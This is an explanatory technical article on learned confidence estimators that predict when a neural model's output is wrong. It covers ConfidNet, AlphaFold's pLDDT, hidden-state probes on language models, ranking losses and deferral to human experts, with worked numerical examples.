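# Learned confidence estimators: predicting when a neural model is wrong, and testing the predictions by rank correlation

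## What a learned confidence estimator is and what it is for

A learned confidence estimator is a model that scores another model's outputs, where a higher score is meant to indicate a better output. Developers train it on past outputs whose quality they know, then run it on new outputs that nobody has checked. Researchers developed the idea in speech recognition in the 1990s. They now use it in image classification, machine translation, protein structure prediction, the outlining of organs and tumours in medical scans, and question answering with language models.

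In all these fields, the neural network whose work needs checking is called the primary model. It takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as the label "cat". A quality metric compares the output with a reference answer, here the label that a person gave the photograph. In everyday use there is no reference answer, so the confidence estimator has to produce a score without one, from the input, the output and often by-products of the primary model's computation.

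Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, formalize this for question answering. They take a question *q* with a reference answer *a*, have a language model produce an answer *r*, and compare *r* with *a* to get a label *z*, which is 1 if *r* is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An estimator can learn from many triples (*q*, *r*, *z*), but at test time it receives only *q* and *r*. The reference answer affects the estimator only through the training labels.

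The primary model is usually frozen, meaning that its training is over and its internal numbers no longer change. In *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) deliberately leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged and try to make it safer to use by flagging predictions that may be wrong. The estimator therefore learns the mistakes of one particular model. Another network trained for the same task would get different inputs wrong, so its ideal estimator would also differ.

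### Probabilities, hidden states and data splits

A classifier ends its computation with one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 2, 1 and −1 for cat, dog and truck become 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest number, and people often read that number, the top probability, as the classifier's confidence. A language model applies the same function to its whole vocabulary each time it produces a word or part of a word.

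Hidden states are the vectors that a network computes at each layer between its input and output. They carry more detail than the final probabilities, and many confidence estimators take them as input. A probe is a small classifier that works on the hidden states of a frozen model.

Developers divide their labelled data into a training split, from which a model learns, and a test split, which they hold back to test it on new examples. Dividing the data takes some care when they also train a confidence estimator, because the primary model makes few mistakes on examples it has already trained on. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested a ResNet-34, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, about 0.25%, against 6.3% of the test images.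 An estimator trained on the same training images would have 127 errors to learn from.

### How good is an output?

The simplest quality measure is whether an output is right or wrong, but even this needs a rule for deciding which. Weintraub, Beaufays and colleagues (1997), in *Neural-Network Based Measures of Confidence for Word Recognition*, counted a recognised word as correct only if the same word appeared in the reference transcript and the two overlapped for more than half of each word's duration. Tan and colleagues used a language model to judge answers, because an answer can match the reference in meaning but share few words with it.

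Other outputs are better or worse by degrees. When a model marks the region of an image that belongs to a tumour or a road, a common measure is intersection over union, which is the number of pixels in both the marked region and the true region divided by the number in at least one of them. If both regions have 100 pixels and share 80, their union has 120 pixels and the score is 80/120, or 0.67.

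A text often has more than one good translation, and researchers trust human ratings most as a measure of quality. These ratings take far more time and money than automatic scores, as *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) notes, so researchers often use automatic metrics instead. Some of these metrics have two versions. For example, the experiments in *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) include XCOMET-REF, which compares a translation with a reference translation, and XCOMET-QE, which does not. QE stands for quality estimation, the translation field's name for scoring without a reference.

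### Three other signals that look similar

A primary model's own top probability requires no extra computation, and any learned estimator has to beat it. Its weakness is that the classifier always picks the answer it gives the highest probability, so even a wrong pick has the highest probability of the available answers. How much a learned estimator can improve on this baseline depends on the primary model.

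In *Confidence Estimation for Translation Prediction*, Gandrabur and Foster (2003) tested this on a tool that suggests the next one to four words as a translator types. They set each threshold to let through 80% of the correct suggestions. For the weakest of their three translation models, thresholding the model's own probability blocked 66% of the wrong suggestions, and thresholding the output of a small neural network trained to predict correctness blocked 77%. For the other two models, whose own probabilities were already better, the gain was about one percentage point. Gains on images can be just as modest. On CIFAR-10, Corbière and colleagues' learned estimator, ConfidNet, raised AUROC from 91.18% with the top probability to 92.05%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

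Disagreement among repeated samples is another possible sign of error. One can run a classifier several times with random parts switched off (a method called Monte Carlo dropout), or ask a language model the same question several times, and see how widely the answers vary. For classifiers, the usual measure of spread is entropy, which is highest when the probability is evenly divided among the classes. Entropy ignores which class holds which probability. In an example from Corbière and colleagues, the probabilities for three classes are 0.65, 0.34 and 0.01 in one prediction and 0.34, 0.65 and 0.01 in another. If the first class is the true one, only the first prediction is right, yet both have the same entropy and the same top probability. Corbière and colleagues also show two photographs of house numbers, one classified correctly and one incorrectly, for which dropout gave equal entropies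 of about 0.79. ConfidNet scored the correctly classified photograph 0.89 and the other 0.45.

Language models can give the same wrong answer every time. Tan and colleagues collected such errors by sampling 15 extra answers to each question and keeping the wrong answers whose meaning all 15 repeated. They tested semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures the spread over the groups, and a probe on the model's hidden states. With Llama3.1-8b on SciQ, a set of science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on these errors, slightly below the 0.5 expected from chance, and the probe had 0.79. On errors that varied from sample to sample, semantic entropy had 0.88 and the probe had 0.92.

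The 0.46 is less surprising given that these errors were selected for having no spread. The probe's result is more informative because it shows that the hidden states held some sign of the error that resampling did not reveal. Stronger models have this problem too. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, repeated errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more frequent as the models grew, while other errors became much rarer.

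Out-of-distribution detection is the task that people most easily confuse with error detection. Guérin and colleagues define a perfect error detector as one that flags exactly the inputs the primary model gets wrong, while a perfect out-of-distribution detector flags exactly the inputs that do not come from the training distribution, whether or not the model gets them right.

When the researchers brightened the CIFAR-10 test images, the ResNet-34 still classified 80% of them correctly at a moderate setting, so a detector that rejected all of these images would discard four correct answers for every wrong one. Accepting wrong answers is more dangerous, and even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images can do this. The researchers simulated such a detector, using their knowledge of where each image came from, in 54 combinations of datasets and classifiers. In 18 of these, the unfamiliar images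 showed classes that the classifier had never learned, so every answer to them was wrong and the detector caught them all. But in at least half of the 18, it missed more than 7% of the errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on ordinary images.

A classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a network that has learned only to tell cars from trucks. It may label a dog "truck" with high probability if the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by how far their hidden states lay from those of the training images. The AUROC was 0.537, close to chance. A learned estimator should give every dog a low score, but one that reads the same hidden states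 is not guaranteed to detect dogs any better.

### Withholding, handing over and choosing

The most direct use of a confidence estimator is to withhold outputs that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold lets fewer errors through but discards more good outputs. If the application only has to accept or reject outputs, it is enough that good ones tend to score higher than bad ones across all the inputs it receives.

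Some decisions need real probabilities. Gandrabur and Foster's tool for translators, for example, chose the length of each suggestion by weighing the typing time a correct suggestion would save against the time lost reading a wrong one. In simulation, the learned scores raised the typing time saved from 17.4% to 19.3% for the best of the three translation models, while perfect choices of length would have saved 24.3%. For the weakest model, the learned scores doubled the saving from 3.2% to 6.4%, but a much simpler correction, multiplying the model's own probability by a fixed number for each suggestion length, did equally well at 6.5%. The simulated translator accepted every correct suggestion immediately, so all of these figures are probably too high.

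When doubtful cases go to a person instead of being discarded, the person's mistakes matter too. Suppose a classifier is right on 60% of a certain group of X-rays, and the radiologist on duty is right on 50% of them. Handing these scans over makes the results worse, yet a threshold on the classifier's confidence would hand them over first. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) analyses this failure for pairs of models, where the second takes over from the first. The first model's confidence is enough to decide when to hand over if the second model is always right, but not if the second is weak on the same inputs that are hard for the first.

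*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) discusses the natural remedy, which is to estimate both the classifier's and the expert's chance of being right and use the answer from whichever has the higher chance. A confidence estimator for the classifier supplies only the first of these estimates. The choice of expert can matter too. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), one experiment simulated three experts from human labels of CIFAR-10 images, with average accuracies between 43% and 45%. The baseline kept the classifier's answer when its confidence was at least 0.5 and otherwise picked an expert at random. When a method that learned where to send each image consulted an expert, that expert was right substantially more often than the baseline's. Since the three experts were almost equally accurate on average, the improvement had to come from which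 images went to which expert.

To help choose the best of several outputs for the same input, a confidence score must rank the better outputs for that input above the worse ones. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, illustrate this with a thought experiment. A language model gets 95% of its answers right on easy questions and 5% on hard ones. A confidence score gives 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. The score matches the true success rates perfectly and would work well for deciding which answers to withhold, but it is useless for picking among ten answers to one question because all ten have the same score.

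Their measurements support this. They had language models answer each question several times and took a vote, weighting each answer by a confidence score. The scores came from the answering model itself, not from a second, trained model, but scores of either kind must meet the same requirement to be useful in a vote. Of the four scoring methods they compared, having the model rate each answer 0 or 1 gave the smallest calibration error, meaning that after a standard adjustment these ratings agreed best with the observed rates of being right. They also improved the vote least. A vote over ten answers weighted this way was only as accurate as a vote over about 11 unweighted ones. The most helpful score was the probability that the model gave to the rating 1, which made ten answers as accurate as 18.6 unweighted ones. Given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, this score favoured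 the right one 62% of the time, against 52% for the 0-or-1 ratings. This advantage is small for any single pair, but it saved nearly half the computation.

When the candidates come from different models, their scores must also be on the same scale. Gandrabur and Foster ran two of their translation models and kept one suggestion each time. The better model alone was right 22.2% of the time. Keeping the suggestion with the higher native probability lowered accuracy to 17.5%, because the two models' probabilities were not comparable. Keeping the one with the higher learned confidence gave 23.9%, and choosing perfectly every time would have given 27.8%.

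### Origins in speech and translation

Speech recognisers of the 1990s made so many mistakes that it was useful to flag individual words that might be wrong. Gillick, Ito and Young (1997), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Confidence Estimation and Evaluation*, interpreted confidence as the probability that a recognised word is correct, and computed it with a statistical model that combined several predictor scores. Weintraub and colleagues used a neural network for the same purpose. From 13 features of each word, including how well it matched the sound, how likely it was in its context, and how many speech sounds it had, the network learned to output 1 for a correct word and 0 for a wrong one. They trained it on about 20,500 words of recorded telephone conversation and tested it on 2,400 others. The recogniser got only 51% of the test words right, so labelling every word correct would have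 given an error rate of 48.9%. The network's error rate was 27.7%, compared with 31.4% for the best single feature.

A separate model also suited people who could not change the recogniser. Yu, Li and Deng (2011), in *Calibration of Confidence Measures In Speech Recognition*, assumed this restriction and corrected the confidence scores in a later processing step.

By 2003 the approach was common in speech recognition but, according to Gandrabur and Foster, "virtually unknown" in other areas of language processing. Their translation tool was an early attempt to use it outside speech recognition. In *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (2004), Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues studied it in detail for whole sentences and single words, using Chinese-to-English translations from a public evaluation. A correct translation is harder to define than a correctly recognised word, and they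 proposed several definitions.

Learned confidence estimators came to image classification later. Corbière and colleagues introduced ConfidNet in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019). One of the conference's reviewers pointed to a very similar task in speech recognition, and another to earlier work by Blatz and colleagues. Both considered the novelty to be the estimator's training target, which was the probability that the classifier had given to the true class.

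## What the estimator is trained to predict

A training target is the number or label that a confidence estimator learns to predict, and it determines what the estimator's score means. A loss function measures how far the score is from the target, and training adjusts the estimator to reduce the average loss. The target can be whether the output is right, the probability the primary model gave to the true answer, the output's quality on a continuous scale, or how two outputs compare.

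### Right or wrong

The simplest target is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and the usual loss is cross-entropy. If the estimator gives an output the score *c*, between 0 and 1, the loss is −log *c* when the output is correct and −log(1 − *c*) when it is wrong. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the output is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong.

Suppose the estimator receives the same input for 100 outputs, 70 of which are correct. It has to give them all the same score, and the average loss is lowest when that score is 0.7. With enough data, an estimator with this target therefore learns the probability that an output is correct, given its input.

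### The probability of the true class

ConfidNet, the estimator from *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, learns to predict the true class probability, which is the probability the classifier gave to the image's correct class. If a classifier gives a photograph of a cat 0.90 for dog and 0.05 for cat, the top probability is 0.90 but the true class probability is 0.05. The two probabilities differ only when the classifier is wrong, because when it is right the true class is also the top class.

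If the true class probability is above 1/2, the classifier is right, because the other classes' probabilities add up to less than 1/2. If it is below 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes, the classifier is wrong, because the *K* probabilities add up to 1 and at least one other class must therefore be above 1/*K*.

When the true class probability is between 1/*K* and 1/2, where *K* is the number of classes, the prediction may be right or wrong. With three classes, this range runs from 0.33 to 0.50. Suppose a classifier gives one photograph of a cat 0.36 for cat, 0.34 for dog and 0.30 for truck, and gives another 0.48 for cat, 0.50 for dog and 0.02 for truck. It gets the first right and the second wrong, but the second has the higher true class probability. Even an estimator that predicted this probability perfectly would rank the wrong prediction above the right one. With 100 classes,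 the range widens to 0.01 to 0.50. On CIFAR-10, however, the paper reports very little overlap between the true class probabilities of right and wrong predictions, possibly because modern networks are overconfident and seldom split their probability so evenly between classes.

Dividing the true class probability by the top probability removes the overlap, because every correct prediction then has a target of 1 and every error has a lower target. In the example, the two photographs would have targets of 1 and 0.96.

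Training ConfidNet takes three steps:

1. Train the classifier in the usual way, then freeze it.
2. Record the true class probability for each training image. Then train a small network of five layers to predict it from the classifier's second-to-last layer. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the target, averaged over the images.
3. Copy the layers that extract features from the image, and adjust the copy together with the confidence network, using smaller training steps and no dropout. The original layers still produce the classifications, so these do not change.

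The paper's main metric is AUPR-Error, which measures how well the estimator detects errors. A stricter threshold catches more errors but usually also flags more correct predictions. AUPR-Error averages the share of flagged predictions that are wrong over all thresholds, and a perfect detector scores 100%. The third training step raised AUPR-Error from 72.68% to 73.68% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

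The table compares ConfidNet with the classifier's top probability. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and CamVid contains street scenes in which the classifier labels every pixel. All values are percentages.

| Dataset and classifier | AUPR-Error, top probability | AUPR-Error, ConfidNet | AUROC, top probability | AUROC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 37.70 | 57.37 | 97.13 | 97.83 |
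| MNIST, small convolutional network | 35.05 | 45.89 | 98.63 | 98.82 |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 48.18 | 50.72 | 93.20 | 93.44 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 45.36 | 49.94 | 91.53 | 92.12 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.99 | 73.68 | 85.67 | 86.28 |
| CamVid, SegNet | 48.53 | 50.51 | 84.42 | 85.02 |

ConfidNet improved both measures every time, but by very different amounts. The large gains in AUPR-Error were on MNIST, where the classifiers make so few mistakes that a few images can change the score a lot. The gains in AUROC were all below one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout had an AUROC of 92.08%, practically the same as ConfidNet's, but a lower AUPR-Error of 46.40%.

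An earlier method uses the true class probability without making it an explicit target. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, added a confidence output *c* to a classifier and trained the two together. Training replaces the classifier's probability for the true class, *p*, with *cp* + (1 − *c*), so a lower *c* gives the classifier a larger hint by moving this probability closer to 1. A penalty of −λ log *c* discourages low values of *c*, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

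With λ at 0.5 and a true class probability of 0.2, lowering *c* from 1 to 0.42 reduces the total loss from 1.61 to 0.84. With a true class probability of 0.9, the same change raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.48. Low confidence therefore reduces the loss only on inputs that are hard for the classifier. During training, *c* often drifted towards 1 for every image, so DeVries and Taylor kept adjusting λ to hold the average penalty near a fixed target. They also gave hints on only half of the images, because the classifier otherwise tended to rely on the hints instead of learning the harder distinctions.

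### Too few errors to learn from

An accurate classifier makes few errors on its training images because training fits it to almost all of them, including many it would get wrong if they were new. The true class probability differs from the top probability only on errors, so an estimator could fit nearly all of this data by copying the top probability.

DeVries and Taylor found that once their classifier got every training image right, the confidence output started to give low scores to easy images. To counter this, they randomly cropped, flipped and partly masked the images, which made them hard enough that the classifier still got some wrong.

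Another remedy is to train the estimator on data held out from the classifier's training, where errors occur at the rate expected for new inputs. Guérin and colleagues' ResNet-34 has a test error rate of 6.3%, so it would make about 315 errors on 5,000 held-out images, more than twice the 127 it makes on its full training set of 50,000. However, the classifier can't train on those 5,000 images, and the estimator has a tenth as many examples as the full training set would provide.

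The ConfidNet paper tested this trade-off by holding out 10% of the training data. AUPR-Error fell from 57.34% to 33.41% for the simpler MNIST classifier, from 50.72% to 47.96% on SVHN and from 49.94% to 48.93% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST classifiers were more than 97% accurate on both training and held-out images, so the small held-out set did not contain more errors than the training set.

Held-out data helped only on CIFAR-100, and the gain was tiny, from 73.68% to 73.85%. The classifier there was right on 95.56% of its training images but only 65.96% of the held-out ones. A held-out set of 5,000 images would contain about 1,700 errors, nearly as many as the roughly 2,000 in the remaining 45,000. Held-out data is thus most useful when the primary model does much worse on new inputs than on its training data and the held-out set is large enough to contain many errors.

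### A continuous quality score

When output quality varies by degree, the estimator can learn to predict how good each output is. One well-known example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold gives each residue (an amino acid in the chain) a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT.

The "p" in pLDDT stands for "predicted", and LDDT is the local distance difference test, which compares a predicted structure with one measured by experiment. For each residue, the test finds the share of distances to its neighbours in the measured structure that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, then averages the four shares. If a residue has 20 neighbours and the prediction reproduces 12, 16, 18 and 20 of the distances at the four tolerances, the shares are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and the score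 is 82.5 out of 100. AlphaFold's version uses one carbon atom to represent each residue.

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, compute pLDDT with a head, a small added network that works on each residue's final hidden state. The antibody model *ABodyBuilder3* uses the same design. Its head divides the scale into 50 bins and uses softmax to give each bin a probability. During training, the developers compare the predicted structure with the measured one to find the bin that contains each residue's true score. They then compute the cross-entropy, here −log of the probability given to that bin, and add it to the structure loss with a weight of only 0.01. The previous version estimated confidence from the disagreement among four separately trained networks, and those estimates correlated less well with the actual errors in position.

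Later systems separate the two tasks further. According to *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, AlphaFold 3 trains its confidence model alongside the structure model but prevents the confidence loss from changing the structure model. Boltz-1 trains the two separately, which made it possible to experiment with one without affecting the other.

Jumper and colleagues tested pLDDT on 10,795 protein chains newer than any structure in AlphaFold's training data. Its Pearson correlation (*r*) with true accuracy was 0.76, where 1 would mean the points fit a straight line perfectly. The best-fitting line was 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17, so chains with a pLDDT of 90 had a true score of about 88.6 on average.

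*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.73 between pLDDT and true accuracy for single residues, measured over 2,756,569 residues from 10,215 recent chains. The fitted line was again close to equality, so pLDDT is nearly right on average. But it accounts for only about 53% of the variation in true accuracy, so it can still be far off for a particular residue.

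The most harmful mistakes are high scores for badly predicted residues. *AlphaFold model quality self‐assessment improvement via deep graph learning* (Verburgt, Zhang and Kihara, 2025) reports that 14.28% of residues with a true LDDT below 50 had a pLDDT above 90 in AlphaFold's public database. When the researchers replaced the confidence head with a larger one that had more information, the share fell to 7.59%. The new head was still trained to predict LDDT, so the choice of target does not fully explain AlphaFold's overconfidence on these residues. They had also removed proteins from the training data if their structure had been measured as part of a larger complex, since it is unfair to score a prediction of one chain alone against the shape it takes among its partners.

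### Learning the order directly

If people will use the scores only to sort outputs, the estimator can learn the order directly. A ranking loss compares two outputs at a time and penalises the estimator unless it scores the better one higher by at least a set margin.

Such a loss requires knowing which of two outputs is better, and right-or-wrong labels cannot separate two outputs that are both right. In *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a finer measure, the share of times that a classifier got each training image right over the hundreds of times it saw that image. An image that it learned late has a lower share than one it learned early, even if it now gets both right. This measure also eases the shortage of errors, because mistakes from early in training still count.

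For two images with shares *c*₁ and *c*₂, where *c*₁ is larger, and confidences κ₁ and κ₂, the loss is

max(0, (*c*₁ − *c*₂) − (κ₁ − κ₂)).

The gap in confidence should be at least as large as the gap in the training record. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.4 and the confidences are 0.95 and 0.80, the loss is 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. If the second confidence drops to 0.40, the loss is zero. Moon and colleagues added this loss to the classifier's ordinary loss and used the classifier's top probability as the confidence. Their method therefore changes the primary model and needs no second model.

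They trained three network designs on each of three image datasets and evaluated the confidence scores with risk-coverage curves, which plot the error rate among accepted predictions against the share accepted. A smaller area under the curve is better, and the ranking loss reduced it in all nine cases. A more accurate classifier can account for part of the reduction, so they also subtracted the smallest area possible at each classifier's accuracy. For a DenseNet classifier on CIFAR-100, the remaining area fell from 0.0386 to 0.0326, but AUPR-Error rose only from 65.18% to 65.22%. For a ResNet on SVHN, the area fell by half and AUPR-Error rose from 38.83% to 43.46%.

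*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses a ranking loss to train a confidence estimator for language models that act as judges. The judge picks the better of two responses, and the estimator learns to give higher confidence to choices that agree with a human's. The estimator is a small network that takes as input the judge's probabilities from repeated runs of the same question, each with a different set of example judgments in the prompt.

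Each training pair consists of one choice that agreed with the human and one that did not, with confidences *C*₁ and *C*₂. For a margin γ, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−(*C*₁ − *C*₂ − γ)/0.1)).

With a margin of 0.1, the loss is 0.31 if the agreeing choice scores 0.8 and the other 0.6, and 3.05 if the scores are swapped. Training needs a loss that changes gradually, so this loss is a smooth approximation to the count of pairs that miss the margin. With no margin and no ties, the expected share of misordered pairs is exactly 1 minus AUROC, so training optimizes AUROC almost directly.

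Jin and colleagues choose the margin using a mathematical bound. They prove that, with high probability, the share of misordered pairs on new data is at most the share of training pairs that miss the margin plus a term that grows with the size of the network's weights and shrinks as the margin widens. More training pairs miss a wider margin, so at each training step their method picks the margin that minimises an approximation of this sum, then updates the weights with the margin fixed.

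When Mistral-7B judged paired responses to instructions from AlpacaEval, its own probability had an AUROC of 0.580. The same small network trained with a plain ranking loss reached 0.618, and the adaptive margin raised this to 0.667. Across three judges and four datasets, the adaptive version always had the fewest misordered pairs, but its AUROC never exceeded 0.79, so many disagreements with humans remained hard to detect.

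Translation researchers often want to know how much better one translation is than another. *PEAR* (2026) introduces a quality estimator that takes a source text and two translations, *a* and *b*, and predicts the difference between their human ratings. If raters gave *a* 90 and *b* 75, the target is 15. A positive prediction favours *a*, a negative one favours *b*, and one near zero indicates that they are about equally good.

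PEAR's loss has two parts. The first is a Huber loss on the gap between the predicted and actual difference. It grows with the square of small gaps but only in proportion to large ones, so a few odd ratings have less influence. The second part penalizes inconsistent predictions. Swapping the translations should only change the sign of the prediction, so the predictions for the two orders should add up to zero. The penalty is the square of their sum, multiplied by a fixed weight. If PEAR predicts 12 in one order and −8 in the other, the sum is 4 and the penalty before weighting is 16.

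The researchers also trained scorers that rate one translation at a time, using the same data and underlying language network, to isolate the effect of the target. They tested both kinds on three language pairs and averaged two measures of agreement with human ratings, one for whole translation systems and one for individual texts. The smaller network scored 68.6 when it rated single translations and 69.4 when it compared two. A network six times as large scored 69.0 and 69.8. Comparing translations gave a small gain of 0.8 points at both sizes, while using the larger network added 0.4.

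An earlier model, MT-RANKER, also reads two translations together but predicts only which is better. On pairs that human raters did not score equally, its largest version was right 65.8% of the time. The smaller PEAR, with about a tenth as many parameters, was right 68.0% of the time, but MT-RANKER was slightly better on Japanese–Chinese. The two models also differ in more than their training targets.

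### Comparing the targets

A right-or-wrong label gives the same target to a near miss and a complete failure. The true class probability differs between them, which may be why ConfidNet detected errors better when trained on it. With everything else unchanged, AUPR-Error on CIFAR-10 was 49.94% with the true class probability and 47.95% with right-or-wrong labels. On CamVid, it was 50.51% and 48.96%. Dividing the true class probability by the top probability gave 48.78% on CIFAR-10 but 51.35% on CamVid, where every pixel is an example and errors are plentiful. This version gives all correct predictions the same target, so it depends more on having enough errors.

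The true class probability is a more detailed target than a right-or-wrong label, but it is not the probability that the prediction is right. Suppose a classifier's probabilities match the real frequencies exactly, and it gives one image 0.60, 0.40 and 0 for three classes and another 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. The second prediction is more likely to be right, at 62% against 60%. An estimator trained with squared error to predict the true class probability learns its average, which is 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.52 for the first image and 0.46 for the second. It would therefore rank the two predictions in the wrong order, and both scores would be too low to serve as probabilities of being right. Training on right-or-wrong labels with cross-entropy avoids both problems if there is enough data.

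A continuous score captures only the kind of quality that its metric measures. LDDT is based on distances between neighbours, so a protein can score well even if two of its well-predicted parts sit at the wrong angle to each other. Structure models therefore often have additional heads. *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* describes one that predicts the error in the relative position and orientation of two parts.

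A score can work for a purpose it was not trained for, but training on a target chosen for that purpose tends to work better. For example, low pLDDT often marks regions of a protein that have no fixed shape. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues used it to detect such regions and got an AUROC of 0.897. A head trained to predict whether an experiment could resolve a residue's position, which is more closely related to whether the region has a fixed shape, got 0.921.

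Ranking losses don't train the estimator to predict the absolute level of quality. Adding 0.1 to every score would leave both Moon and colleagues' loss and Jin and colleagues' loss unchanged. Jin and colleagues still needed 500 separately labelled examples to choose a threshold for accepting only judgments that agree with humans at least 85% of the time.

PEAR has the same limitation, since a pair of excellent translations and a pair of terrible ones can both have a difference of zero. But anything that affects both translations equally, such as a difficult source text, cancels out of the target. This suits choosing among several outputs for one input.

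Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, however, because twenty translation systems make 190 pairs for each text. PEAR can instead compare each system's output with one fixed translation of the text, which takes only 20 comparisons. The fixed translation does not have to be good. Replacing a human translation with the output of by far the weakest system in the test barely changed PEAR's position among competing metrics.

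## What the estimator looks at

Estimators with the same training target can take different inputs. Some use only a few numbers computed from the output, such as the top probability, and others use the primary model's hidden states. A third kind runs a separate network on only the primary model's input and output. The choice of inputs affects who can build the estimator, how much compute it needs, and whether it still works after someone replaces the primary model.

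### Statistics of the output

The features that take the least computation come directly from the primary model's probabilities. Common ones are the top probability, the entropy and the margin, which is the gap between the two highest probabilities. These measures can rank predictions differently. Suppose a classifier gives three classes 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for one image and 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 for another. The first prediction has the higher top probability and the lower entropy, which both indicate more confidence, but its margin is only 0.01, compared with 0.22 for the second.

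A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the tokens' probabilities. Two tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.81, and ten give about 0.35. Longer answers therefore get lower probabilities even when the model is equally sure at each step, so many estimators average over the tokens.

Prompt length can also be informative. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used only the number of tokens in the prompt to predict whether Qwen3-4B, a small language model, would solve a programming task, and got an AUROC of 0.657.

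The best statistic depends on what counts as an error. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that identifies molecules from mass spectra. The model predicts 4,096 yes-or-no features of the molecule, then looks for the best match among candidates from a database. Uncertainty about the candidates best predicted whether the model had found the right molecule, while uncertainty about the features predicted this poorly. Uncertainty about the features worked best for predicting whether the features themselves were right.

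A learned estimator can start from the top probability and correct it. *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2022) does this with a method called RED, for residual-based error detection. The residual is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the top probability. At a top probability of 0.9, the residual is therefore 0.1 for a right prediction and −0.9 for a wrong one. RED learns to predict the residual and adds its prediction to the top probability, without changing the classifier's answers.

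The prediction comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar examples have similar residuals. A function called a kernel measures similarity. RED's kernel adds the similarity of the two inputs to the similarity of their full lists of class probabilities, so RED also uses the input. The predicted residual is

*r̄* = **k**ᵀ(**K** + σ²**I**)⁻¹**r**,

where **r** lists the training residuals, **k** lists the new example's similarity to each training example, **K** holds the similarities among the training examples, **I** is the identity matrix, and σ² allows for noise.

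Suppose there is only one training example, the wrong prediction with a residual of −0.9. Its similarity to itself is 1, and σ² is 0.25. A new prediction also has a top probability of 0.9 and has a similarity of 0.8 to the training example. The predicted residual is 0.8 × (−0.9)/1.25 = −0.58, which lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.32. If the similarity were 0, the score would stay at 0.9. The Gaussian process also computes a variance for each correction, which is 0.49 when the similarity is 0.8 and 1 when it is 0. A high variance therefore indicates that the new example is unlike the training example.

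Qiu and Miikkulainen tested RED on 125 public datasets. Its average precision at detecting errors was significantly better than the top probability's on 87 of them and never significantly worse. By AUROC, it was significantly better on 61 and worse on one. The relative gains were largest where the training data contained few errors, probably because RED falls back on the top probability when it has little to learn from. It can't learn anything if the classifier makes no errors. When they added random inputs to the test sets, RED's variance detected them significantly better than the top probability did on 101 datasets and worse on nine.

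On CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 classifier, RED's average precision was 49.9%, against 47.1% for the top probability and 45.8% for ConfidNet. However, every method used the classifier's logits as input. ConfidNet normally uses a hidden layer, so this result is weak evidence of how RED and ConfidNet compare when each has its usual inputs.

### A linear probe on a language model

A language model computes a hidden state for every token at every layer. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 2,560 numbers. A linear probe takes one of these lists, **h**, and in its usual form, as in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), computes

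*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

The probe multiplies each number in **h** by the matching weight in **w**, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. For example, a sum of 2 becomes 0.88. Training on right-or-wrong labels adjusts only **w** and *b*.

Di Cicco trained such a probe on 444 programming tasks, labelled by whether Qwen3-4B's first attempt passed the tests. The input was the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. To measure how much of the probe's accuracy came from length, Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from each of the hidden state's 2,560 numbers and still got an AUROC of 0.842.

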